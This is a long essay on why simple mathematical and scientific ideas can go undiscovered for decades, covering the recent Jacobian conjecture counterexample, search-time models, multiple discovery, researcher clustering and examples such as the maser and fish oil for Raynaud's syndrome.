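The product of a linear polynomial, as + bt, and a quadratic one, cs² + dst + et², is a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors. Any one of them can serve as the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic. A counterexample needs this merging of points, but it must not merge points that are close together. Multiplication meets the second requirement as long as the linear polynomial has no factor in common with the quadratic, because a small change in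 the cubic moves its factors only slightly and one can still tell which factor was the linear one.

The dimensions still have to match. The two polynomials have five coefficients between them, and the cubic has four. Doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic doesn't change the product, so Tao removes that freedom with one equation. He then fixes one coefficient of the cubic, which leaves three dimensions on each side. But the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, and the allowed pairs form a curved surface inside a five-dimensional space. For the right choice of coefficient, three coordinates and some polynomials describe this surface completely, as if it were ordinary space that had been bent. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

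The three points in the check share the image (−1/4, 0, 0) because they correspond to different linear factors of the cubic it stands for, s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The first point corresponds to choosing t, the second to s − t/2 and the third to s + t/2.

Others soon extended the result. According to Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), Gallagher posted an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and three days later Speyer gave another geometric account, based on the tangent lines of a plane curve. In September Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that one could have found the map with very elementary mathematics.

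He started from the fact that if a polynomial map can be undone, none of its formulas splits into smaller factors. A map with a constant determinant and a formula that does split must therefore be a counterexample. He took x(1 + xy + x²z) as the third formula, let z appear only to the first power in the other two, and chose the simplest option at every later step. The determinant then had only three parts: a multiple of z², a multiple of z, and the rest. Once he had made the first two vanish, he had three unknown numbers left instead of 360, and he could solve for them by hand. The answer was Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled.

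Van den Essen already knew that this approach would work, because his former student Stefan Maubach had pointed out to him on the phone that Alpöge's third formula splits. Without that hint, someone making the same simple choices would have had no reason to prefer them to hundreds of others. Even knowing the answer, van den Essen at first thought that the still simpler formula x + x²y was too much to hope for, but it also worked.

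### Whether belief in the conjecture got in the way

People who think a conjecture is true will probably try to prove it, as several mathematicians did with the Jacobian conjecture. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous in their day, published or claimed proofs with subtle errors. According to 李, in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, Yitang Zhang, who later became known for work on gaps between primes, spent his doctorate trying to prove the conjecture from a lemma that turned out to be false. No amount of this work could have succeeded in three or more variables.

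But belief in the conjecture was never very firm. Some specialists had long suspected that it was false for large numbers of variables. Monash Lens quotes a 2017 remark from an online forum that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample. Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had thought, and Claude replied that they were divided. This is weak evidence, since Claude also insisted in the same reply that no counterexample existed. Published papers can't settle what mathematicians believed either, because a failed search for a counterexample usually leaves nothing to publish.

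It seems more likely that people who looked for counterexamples looked elsewhere. Much of the effort went into the two-variable case, where mathematicians had confirmed the conjecture for every degree up to 100. In 1982 Bass, Connell and Wright proved that it was enough to consider maps of degree three, as long as the number of variables was unlimited. That made low degrees and many variables a natural place to search. The counterexample had three variables and degree seven. This is a guess about motives, and a survey of what algebraists had tried would be better evidence.

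### A short proof after 27 years

With the sensitivity conjecture, by contrast, people believed the right answer and were trying to prove it. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy posed it in 1992 as a question about two measures of how complicated a yes-or-no function is. That year Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial showed that it would follow from a statement about cubes. The statement is that if you pick more than half of the 2^n corners of an n-dimensional cube, some corner you picked must be joined by edges to at least √n others that you picked.

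Hao Huang proved in 2019 that it must. He made a table with a row and a column for each corner and a 1 wherever an edge joins two corners, then changed some of the 1s to −1 so that every square face of the cube had an odd number of minus signs. The two routes between opposite corners of a face then cancel out, so multiplying the table by itself gives n times the identity matrix. The table's eigenvalues, which describe how much it stretches space in particular directions, are therefore all √n or −√n. A theorem that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in the nineteenth century completes the proof.

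The main argument takes about two pages, and experts had checked it within days. Everything in it was available in 1992, and Huang had returned to the problem on and off since 2012. A student can verify the minus signs once someone suggests them, but signs do not appear in the original question.

### How long a search takes

Suppose that N researchers work independently and that each has a chance p of finding a particular idea in a year. If Np is small, the chance that someone finds it in a given year is about Np, so the expected wait is about 1/(Np) years. With 500 researchers and p = 1/20,000, that is 40 years. A researcher working alone would expect to need 20,000 years, so no individual could be blamed much for missing the idea.

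The wait also depends a great deal on luck. In this example, there is a 12% chance that someone finds the idea within five years and an 8% chance that it takes more than a century. Half of these ideas are found within 28 years. A historian who compared an idea that took five years with one that took a hundred would probably look for a reason, though the difference might be due only to luck.

The hit rate p is the number of candidates a researcher tries in a year multiplied by the share that are right. A researcher who tries 10,000 a year, of which one in 200 million is right, has a hit rate of 1/20,000. Faster checking increases only the number tried, and sometimes not by much. If it takes nine minutes to think of a candidate and one minute to check it, making the check instant speeds up the search by 11%.

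The second number depends on how well a searcher can predict which candidates will work. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* distinguishes three kinds of search space. In a random landscape, each result is independent of the others, as when biologists look for new species, so searchers can only test more candidates. In a rugged landscape, each result is evidence about its near neighbours. A regular landscape has a deeper pattern, so even distant results can help a clever searcher predict what will work. Cunningham expects AI to help mainly in regular landscapes.

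The same problem can belong to more than one of these kinds, depending on how you describe it. The Jacobian problem looks random when described as a list of 360 coefficients, because changing one coefficient of a correct answer generally ruins it, but it has a lot of structure when described as a question about factoring cubics. Much of the work of discovery was finding the second description. The formula 1/(Np) represents that step only as an unexplained increase in p.

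### Apple pickers and multiple discovery

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded pickers, each reaching at random for one apple on a tree that holds 1,000. A given picker misses a given apple with probability 0.999, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. About 368 apples therefore stay on the tree, even though there were as many pickers as apples. A second thousand pickers would take about 230 of those, and a third thousand only about 85 more.

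Price used the apples to explain multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently find the same thing. Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, had collected 264 cases. The tree gives nearly the same pattern:

| People who reach for the same apple or discovery | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
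| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton argued from multiple discoveries that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. This doesn't follow from the multiples alone, because Price's apple pickers produce plenty of doubles and triples while missing more than a third of the fruit. But nobody has counted the missed discoveries, so the 368 is extrapolated from the lower rows of the table.

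The model fits worst in the bottom row. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) compares Merton's list with three larger ones, including one of 1,434 cases that Dean Keith Simonton took a decade to collect. It reports that the number of finders per discovery follows a power law, with many-finder discoveries far more common than independent chance would produce. The natural explanation is that some problems attract many more researchers than others. The remaining apples are then more likely to go unpicked. Suppose that 100 apples attract an average of 5.5 pickers each, and the other 900 attract an average of half a picker each. There are still 1,000 pickers, but they leave about 546 apples on the tree.

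Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that count all the ideas in a field, because lists of famous coincidences don't show how common multiple discovery is. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of this happening to a given project was around 2.5%. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents, the rate was about 0.02%.

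Clancy then asked what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If other people have a 2% to 3% chance of finding the idea each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have found it after twenty years. The example of 500 researchers above falls in this range, at 2.5% a year. Important ideas are probably found sooner, since more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins in the database attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody will have found the idea after twenty years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance is clear only in hindsight.

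These figures depend on the large assumption that the chance of discovery stays constant for two decades. Clancy's other evidence comes from times when politics kept scientists apart. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different subjects, and each side had results that the other lacked. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. When the borders opened, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

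### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows the hit rate for an open problem in advance, so failure to solve it is evidence that the problem is hard. The formula 1/(Np) leaves this out because it treats the hit rate as known. Under that formula, a thousand years of failure would not change the estimated chance of success in the next year.

In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple way to handle problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem will take a fixed amount of work to solve, but we can't say how much, even to within a factor of ten, it is reasonable to treat every doubling of the total effort as equally likely to solve it. If the amount is between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling has about a 10% chance, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years is as likely to solve the problem as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

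The same reasoning applies to a whole field. If a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about ten and ten that take about a hundred, solving the three groups takes about 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before and yields the same number of solutions. Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns. He expects it to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and it assumes that harder problems aren't also more valuable. As evidence, he cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that the number of first-rate discoveries grew steadily while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt also cites the roughly constant rate at which the United States approves new drugs despite rising budgets, though he admits that this may have other causes.

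A related model gives the chance of success after a period of failure. Instead of a single hit rate, assume a range of possible rates that follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with two parameters a and b. The parameter a sets how optimistic we are, and b, measured in units of effort, matters less and less as work accumulates. If n units of effort have failed, lower rates become more plausible, and the updated distribution has parameters a and b + n. The chance that a further m units will succeed is then

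1 − ((b + n)/(b + n + m))^a.

When b is small compared with n, the result depends only on how m compares with n:

| Further effort, compared with all past effort | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 9% | 5% |
| As much again | 50% | 29% |
| Nine times as much | 90% | 68% |

The chance of success from one extra unit of effort is about a/n, which agrees with a formula in Cotton-Barratt's first essay. A field that has worked on a problem for 1,000 researcher-years would get little from ten more, and even doubling its total effort would give it at most an even chance. But in the model, the chance depends on effort, not calendar time. If a field suddenly had enough searchers to do as much work in one year as it had in the past eighty combined, it would have the same 50% or 29% chance in that year.

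Both models assume that the problem has a solution of the kind people are looking for. The years spent trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture for three variables shouldn't count toward n when estimating how soon someone would find a counterexample. That work had no chance of producing one, except when a failed proof gave someone a clue. The models also don't apply when we know too much about a problem. Cotton-Barratt points out that an extra $100 won't give the world fusion power today, because we can see that the solution isn't that close.

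### What independence leaves out

All these calculations assume that every researcher-year has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier work. But researchers build on one another. Huang could use the link between the sensitivity conjecture and cubes because Gotsman and Linial had found it 27 years earlier, so his chance of success was higher than theirs had been. Researchers can also avoid repeating each other's failures if somebody reports them, but in a blind search this only about halves the expected number of tries. The anagram *GTIDHNIHS* has 90,720 orderings. Someone guessing at random needs 90,720 tries on average to solve it if they forget every guess, and about 45,360 if they cross off each failure.

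Duplication can delay a discovery much more than that. If the 500 researchers in the earlier example are in ten groups of fifty, and everyone in a group tries the same things, there are only ten independent searchers, and the expected wait rises from 40 years to 2,000. Recruiting another 500 people into the same ten groups would not shorten the wait.

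## Many researchers searching in the same places

The number of researchers in a field can overstate how widely it has been searched, even when no two people try the same thing, because most of them may work in the same few areas. Suppose a field has 500 researchers and ten equally promising areas, and 95% of the researchers work in two of them. Each popular area then has about 237 people, and each of the other eight has about 3. If the field doubles in size and the newcomers choose areas in the same proportions, the two popular areas will gain 475 people between them, and each neglected area will gain about three.

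Suppose that every area contains the same number of undiscovered simple ideas, and that a researcher in the right area has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a given idea in a year. By the formula for independent search, finding an idea takes an average of 40 years with 50 people in each area, and over 600 years with 3. The table shows the share of ideas that researchers would find within 40 years under each arrangement.

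| Arrangement | People in each popular area | People in each neglected area | Ideas found in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, spread evenly | 50 | 50 | 63% |
| 500 people, 95% in two areas | 237 | 3 | 25% |
| 1,000 people, 95% in two areas | 475 | 6 | 29% |
| 500 people, after 50 move to neglected areas | 212 | 9 | 33% |
| The clustered 500, plus 500 newcomers in neglected areas | 237 | 66 | 78% |

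Moving 50 researchers to less popular areas does more than hiring 500 who choose the popular ones. This assumes the ten areas are equally promising, which researchers in the popular ones would probably dispute.

### Why researchers gather

Researchers mostly learn what to work on from people who already work on it. Students take up their supervisors' problems and methods and read the same papers as their colleagues. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists connected only a small percentage of the available facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and did so faster when the facts had started out close together in the citation network. In *A crowded frontier*, the sociologist James Evans argues that fast circulation of results makes this worse, because scientists who all read the same advances can imagine only the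 same combinations of ideas.

Careers also depend on publishing steadily. Adding a detail to a familiar problem produces a paper that reviewers understand, which is safer than spending three years on a neglected problem and, if it yields nothing, having little to show a hiring committee. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues warn that working on little-studied genes could put junior scientists' careers at risk. The researcher John Wentworth similarly complains that people in AI alignment choose problems because they are tractable.

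In human genetics, funding seems to reproduce the imbalance rather than correct it. Half of all publications on human protein-coding genes concern 5% of the genes, so a gene in that group gets on average 19 times as many papers as one outside it. The US National Institutes of Health has grants for exploratory research that don't require preliminary data. Stoeger and colleagues found that these grants closely follow the same pattern, as do the agency's grants for innovative research and for training. They estimate that studying every gene adequately would take at least fifty years at the current rate.

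The physicist Leo Szilard made fun of this in a 1948 story that *Deep Reads* recommends. In it, a rich man learns that he can slow science down by endowing grants. The most productive scientists would leave their laboratories to sit on grant committees, and everyone else would take up whatever problems were fashionable and sure to produce a paper.

Researchers also look for problems that suit the instruments they have bought or the difficult techniques they have learned. *Rediscovery in science* argues that ready-made laboratory kits limit experiments, because researchers use the kit that is available even when another method would be better. A protein is easier to study if companies already sell reagents for detecting it, and they are more likely to sell them for proteins that many people study. Sequencing the human genome gave biologists a list of all the neglected proteins, but *Hidden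 in plain sight* cites an estimate that 70% of research on human proteins still concerns the 10% that were known before then. It lists research tools among the likely causes, along with career timelines, funding priorities and peer review.

### Obvious ideas that nobody tries

A researcher who has a simple idea may assume that someone else must have tried it. If anyone had tried it and succeeded, the whole field would know, but people seldom report failures, so hearing nothing is a bad sign. If an experiment initially seems to have a 10% chance of working, a researcher who thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody has already tried it should lower that estimate to about 1%. A researcher who puts the chance of an earlier attempt at 20% should lower the estimate only to about 8%.

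The reasoning is valid in both cases. But if everyone assumes that an earlier attempt was 90% likely and so skips the experiment, nobody has tried it and everyone is wrong. Nothing corrects the mistake, and adding more people who think the same way makes it worse, because a larger field makes an earlier attempt seem even more likely.

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky sorts the causes of this kind of failure into three groups. Sometimes the people who make a decision don't benefit from making it well. Sometimes those who know something can't convince those who need to know it. Above all, a group can be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Scientists might all be better off if they spread out, but the first to leave a popular area would lose colleagues, reviewers and grants.

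He therefore distinguishes a field that has missed something from one in which an insider could profit from noticing. In a stock market, anyone who sees a mistake in a price can make money by trading on it, and that trade helps correct the price. A biologist who correctly sees that a gene is neglected cannot make such a trade. On this view, it is reasonable to trust a share price and still doubt that biologists have tried every obvious experiment.

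Yudkowsky's own example is winter depression, which doctors treat with bright light. His wife had a severe case that a standard light box didn't relieve. Much more light was the obvious thing to try, but he couldn't find a study of it. He filled their home with bulbs, and she seemed to recover. One patient without a comparison group is weak evidence that the treatment works. At least one other person had already tried much brighter lights and written about it online.

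Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputes another of Yudkowsky's examples. Yudkowsky held that the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years, that outsiders could see this, and that the economy improved once the bank changed its policy. Barnett argues that Japan's growth record does not support this account, and that this undermines a key point of the book. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, likes the book much better, and says it is about when a person can reasonably act as if they know better than the experts.

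If Barnett is right, an outsider with a convincing story about bad incentives was still too confident about what the experts had missed. Such overconfidence matters less when an idea is easy to check. Nobody can rerun Japan's monetary policy, but someone who thinks a field has overlooked a short experiment can run it in a week. Even with a 1% chance of success, the experiment is worth doing if success would be worth more than a hundred weeks of work.

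### What scientists choose to publish

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often biomedical researchers try something new. They took about 6.5 million abstracts that indexers had labelled with two or more chemicals, and linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same article. They then classified each link published between 1983 and 2008 by whether it repeated a known link, joined two known chemicals for the first time, or involved a chemical that was new to the network.

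Repeats made up 85.8% of the links, new pairs of known chemicals 12.4%, and links with new chemicals 1.8%. These shares hardly changed over 25 years, even though the ratio of untested pairs to known links rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008. Many of those pairs are surely not worth testing, but the number of good ones probably grew.

The 85.8% figure probably makes researchers look more timid than they are, because it counts links rather than papers. An article that combines one chemical with nine others for the first time contains 9 new links. If people have studied those nine together before, it also contains 36 old links, so 80% of its links are repeats even though its main idea is new.

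Foster and colleagues also estimated whether novel research earns enough citations to justify its risk. Papers with only repeated links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who wants citations should therefore choose a project with a new link only if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed as a safe one (8.38/11.00 = 0.76). For a new chemical, the threshold is 65%. They think risky projects are unlikely to reach these thresholds, but they couldn't check because failed projects don't appear in the data. If they are right, a scientist who wants citations should nearly always choose safe projects. Winners of 137 scientific prizes published unusual links more often than other scientists did, so the hope of fame may explain why some scientists take the risk.

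In a follow-up, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues examined how these habits affect the speed of discovery. They modelled science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network, and compared the choices in millions of articles with other strategies. Biomedical scientists tend to work close to molecules that are already central and important. In their model, this slows discovery, especially in mature fields, and more risk and less repetition would speed it up. The effect of maturity makes sense, because more of the relationships around central molecules are already known in a mature field. But the speed of uncovering a network is only a rough measure of how well a strategy finds useful links.

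If clustering wastes effort, larger fields should get less from each additional paper. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the older work it built on. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers are disruptive, compared with 27% at 10,000 papers a year and 13% at 100,000. The most-cited papers are also harder to displace in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's rises from 0.25 in the smallest of these fields to 0.74 in the largest.

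These are shares, and the totals still go up. The share of papers that are among the most disruptive, meaning the top 5% on the measure, falls from 8.8% in the small field to 0.6% in the large one, but their number rises from 88 a year to 600. The large field publishes a hundred times as many papers and about seven times as many highly disruptive ones.

Field size may not be the cause. In their supplement, Chu and Evans describe another possibility, that a young field tries many directions, settles on a fruitful one, and then grows because it has settled. They still find an effect of size after controlling for time, but say their analysis can't rule out other causes. A blog post on the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the study's hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that an individual or a small laboratory can validate,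 such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. If this is right, an easily checked idea can still spread through a crowded field once somebody has it. Crowding would then delay such ideas mainly by keeping researchers from looking where they might find them.

### After a star scientist dies

These studies all compare fields or papers that differ in many ways. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin came closer to an experiment in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared the 3,076 small subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived.

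After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. The extra papers came mostly from established scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers dealt with the subfield's main topics but drew on literature from outside it, and a disproportionate number became influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

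So people nearby had useful ideas but stayed away while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous person on that person's own subject. It seems less likely that stars used their power to keep rivals out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the committees that review grants and only three had recently edited journals. The increase was about 13% in subfields that lost one of the more cited stars, and close to zero in the others. Entry was also weaker where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

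The total number of papers in these subfields barely changed, with an estimated rise of 5.2% that could be due to chance, but the mix of authors changed, and so did the earlier work those authors knew. The newcomers' papers rarely overturned what the subfield believed, and citation counts can't show whether a discovery would otherwise have come decades later. The study covers only the life sciences and cautions against applying its results to pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or to particle physics, where they are enormous.

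### Whether AI tools narrow the search

Papers that use AI have so far been slightly more clustered by subject than other papers, although AI could help a field spread out by making unfamiliar areas easier to enter. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and found 310,957 that used AI. They represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread across it. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many researchers were building on the same popular work without paying attention to one another.

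The main reason seems to be that AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists who use them choose subjects where it is plentiful. They also have a strong incentive to keep doing so. They published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations, though this may be partly because more ambitious scientists take up AI sooner.

A difference of 4.63% is small, and it doesn't mean science as a whole covers less ground than it used to, because AI papers were only 0.75% of the total. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the period they studied came before large language models, and the most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which find patterns in existing data. Research by AI systems that choose their own questions might be more or less clustered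 than this.

The sociologist Evans co-wrote this study and the ones by Foster and colleagues, Rzhetsky and colleagues, and Chu and Evans. All four also measure clustering through published papers, so they are less independent than studies by separate groups using different kinds of data. But two biologists, He and Zhang (2009), found a similar pattern in three decades of yeast research. Their paper, *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, reports that researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones and that this slowed innovation.

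Researchers who cluster in the same area evidently manage to choose different projects. In the surveys of multiple discovery described earlier, only about 3% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. However, these researchers may still share the same assumptions about which kinds of project could work.

### Models of divided labour

Philosophers of science have asked how a scientific community should divide its work, and whether selfish scientists would divide it that way. Philip Kitcher started this discussion in 1990 with the case of two methods for solving one problem. To illustrate his argument, suppose that 100 scientists choose between two approaches, A and B. Exactly one is right, and everyone agrees that A has an 80% chance of being the right one and B has a 20% chance. If n people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability n/(n + 20), so each extra person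 helps less than the one before.

If each of the 100 scientists chooses the approach more likely to be right, they all work on A and have a 67% chance of solving the problem. The best division, with 73 people on A and 27 on B, raises that chance to 74%. If the scientists instead care only about credit, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to get it, people will move from A to B until the chance of credit is the same on both. That leaves 92 on A and 8 on B, with a 71% chance of success, which is higher than when they all choose A because they want to be right.

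In 2003, Michael Strevens extended the argument to explain the priority rule, which gives the first person to make a discovery all the credit and the runner-up none. Society gains almost nothing from a second discovery of the same thing, and Strevens argued that the priority rule is especially good at dividing researchers efficiently among projects under this condition.

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, scientists know what the approaches are and roughly how likely each is to work. Competition for credit might lead eight of them to choose approach B. But an overlooked idea is usually one that nobody has listed as an option, so competition can't lead anyone to choose it.

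In 2009 Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon modelled scientists as explorers on a map. Each point represents a way of studying a topic, and its height represents how important the results would be. The scientists can see only the ground near them. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Mavericks did far better than followers, and adding a few to a population of followers helped the whole group. The paper became a popular argument for rewarding unconventional scientists.

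Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson re-examined the model in 2015 and found errors behind its conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking new approaches isn't necessarily the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon hadn't shown that mixing strategies helps. When they used more complicated maps, though, they also found reason to doubt that scientists gain much by learning from one another. In a later simulation, *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, mavericks again had the advantage, reaching the true theory fastest whether it was simple or complex. Unlike the earlier mavericks, these help because they can move between theories that other scientists' stricter rules keep apart. The advantage of mavericks therefore depends a good deal on how the programmer defines them.

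Kevin Zollman studied what happens when scientists share results. Imagine doctors who know that an old treatment works half the time but don't know that a new one works 51% of the time. Each uses whichever treatment seems better, and learns from their own patients and from those of the doctors they are in contact with. If one of them tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is a 35% chance that it will help four or fewer. If every doctor hears about an early run of bad luck, they may all give up on the new treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would change their minds. When fewer doctors hear about it, some keep using the new treatment long enough to find out that it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections settled on the better treatment more often, though they took longer.

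This result also depends on the model's parameters. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the parameters in Zollman's model and found that fewer connections between scientists helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small samples and treatments of almost equal quality. Otherwise more communication did no harm and saved time.

Experiments with people have produced mixed results on whether groups search better when information spreads efficiently. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on hard statistical problems. They controlled how efficiently each group could pass on information, and the groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes another laboratory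 experiment in which close contact helped a group at first, but good solutions then spread so fast that people explored less. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, however, players searched a hidden map for oil, and the groups with efficient networks did better, even though the map had features that should have favoured inefficient networks.

Together, the models give good reason to want some researchers working on unpopular approaches. They don't provide a reliable estimate of how many, and they offer only weak support for restricting communication as a way to achieve this.

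### When crowding makes sense

The most common good reason to crowd into an area is that it is better than the others. He and Zhang found that yeast researchers tended to study the important subjects earlier, so the familiar subjects were familiar partly because they mattered. Some work, such as building a particle accelerator, also needs many people. If the work in a neglected area requires thirty people, having three may be worse than having none. People who work on similar problems can also check each other's results. And when a new tool opens up an area, many ideas there may be easy to find for a few years.

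How long researchers should stay in an area depends on how much work they have already done there. During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how to divide a search among the possible locations of a submarine, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose that an idea lies in one area with 90% probability and in another with 10%, and that a researcher-year in the right area again has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. Everyone should begin in the likelier area. Each unsuccessful researcher-year makes that area less promising, and after about 4,400 of them the two areas are equally promising. From then on, the field should divide its researchers evenly between them.

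A field of 50 people would take 88 years to reach that point, so its researchers would be right to ignore the second area for a lifetime. A field of 500 would reach it in nine years, and a field of 5,000 in less than one. The more people a field has, the sooner some of them should search areas that look unpromising.

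## Ideas that were found and then overlooked

Some ideas that seem to have been discovered late had already been in print for years, or existed in pieces that nobody had put together. Sending researchers into neglected areas does little to bring such ideas to light. Somebody has to connect the pieces, or find the old paper, believe it or test it.

### The two halves of the maser

The maser, the forerunner of the laser, produces microwaves of a very pure frequency. It depends on stimulated emission, an idea from physics, and feedback, an idea from radio engineering. Albert Einstein showed in 1917 that when radiation of the right wavelength strikes an atom with energy to spare, the atom can release more radiation of the same wavelength. Experiments in the 1920s confirmed this stimulated emission, but Hecht writes in *The Discovery of the Laser* that it seemed to be only of academic interest.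 Radio engineers had used feedback since about 1912, feeding part of an amplifier's output back into its input so that the circuit kept oscillating at one frequency.

Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, combined the two in 1951. He planned to pass a beam of ammonia molecules through an electric field that would let only the energetic ones into a metal box. Microwaves bouncing around the box would make some molecules emit more microwaves, which would make other molecules emit too. He and his student James Gordon had a maser working in 1954.

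The historian Joan Bromberg, in *Amazing Light* (Invention & Technology), attributes the long wait to the separation between physicists and engineers. Before the Second World War, few physicists worked with oscillators and few radio engineers knew quantum theory. Radar brought the two groups together. Townes spent the war designing radar systems at Bell Laboratories, and afterwards physicists could get surplus radar equipment for their experiments. Siegman (2006), in *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, asks whether Einstein had even come across an amplifier when he proposed stimulated emission.

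Physicists gained both know-how and equipment during the Second World War, so the date of the maser doesn't show which one they had lacked. The laser is better evidence that they had lacked the know-how, because Whinnery, in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers*, judges that the technology of the 1930s was good enough for some lasers, such as the helium-neon type. In 1939 the Russian physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed using stimulated emission to amplify light, but he didn't pursue it.

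Townes also had to persuade people. Niels Bohr told him that the maser was not possible. John von Neumann said the same at a party in Princeton, then came back 15 minutes later and agreed that Townes was right, according to Laser Focus World's *Scientist's life traces laser's history*. Their doubt was reasonable, because each molecule spends so little time in the box that the uncertainty principle seems to rule out a sharp frequency. To see why the maser works anyway, one has to recognize that the molecules act together. Although von Neumann checked the principle quickly, Townes took about three years to build the device.

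### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment by reading two sets of medical articles that nobody seemed to have read together. One set reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes, tended to have unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. The other set reported that fish oil thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump and relaxed blood vessels.

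Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. He could find no article that had suggested this, and articles on fish oil and articles on Raynaud's hardly ever cited each other. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge", because anyone could have put them together from published work.

This kind of reasoning can easily go wrong, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might be an effect of the syndrome rather than a cause. Only a trial could settle the question, and DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published one in 1989, with 32 patients. They chilled the patients before treatment and again after several weeks of fish oil or olive oil. Among patients with no underlying disease who had an attack the first time, 5 of the 11 who took fish oil had none the second time, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. If fish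 oil had no effect, a result at least this favourable would happen about 12% of the time. The fish oil group also withstood the cold longer before an attack began. Patients whose symptoms came from another disease did not benefit.

The trial therefore gave Swanson's idea modest support. In 1988 he had linked magnesium to migraine in the same way. But two successes are too few to show how often the method works. A literature covering 10,000 substances and diseases has about 50 million possible pairs, and many that share an intermediate step will have no useful connection.

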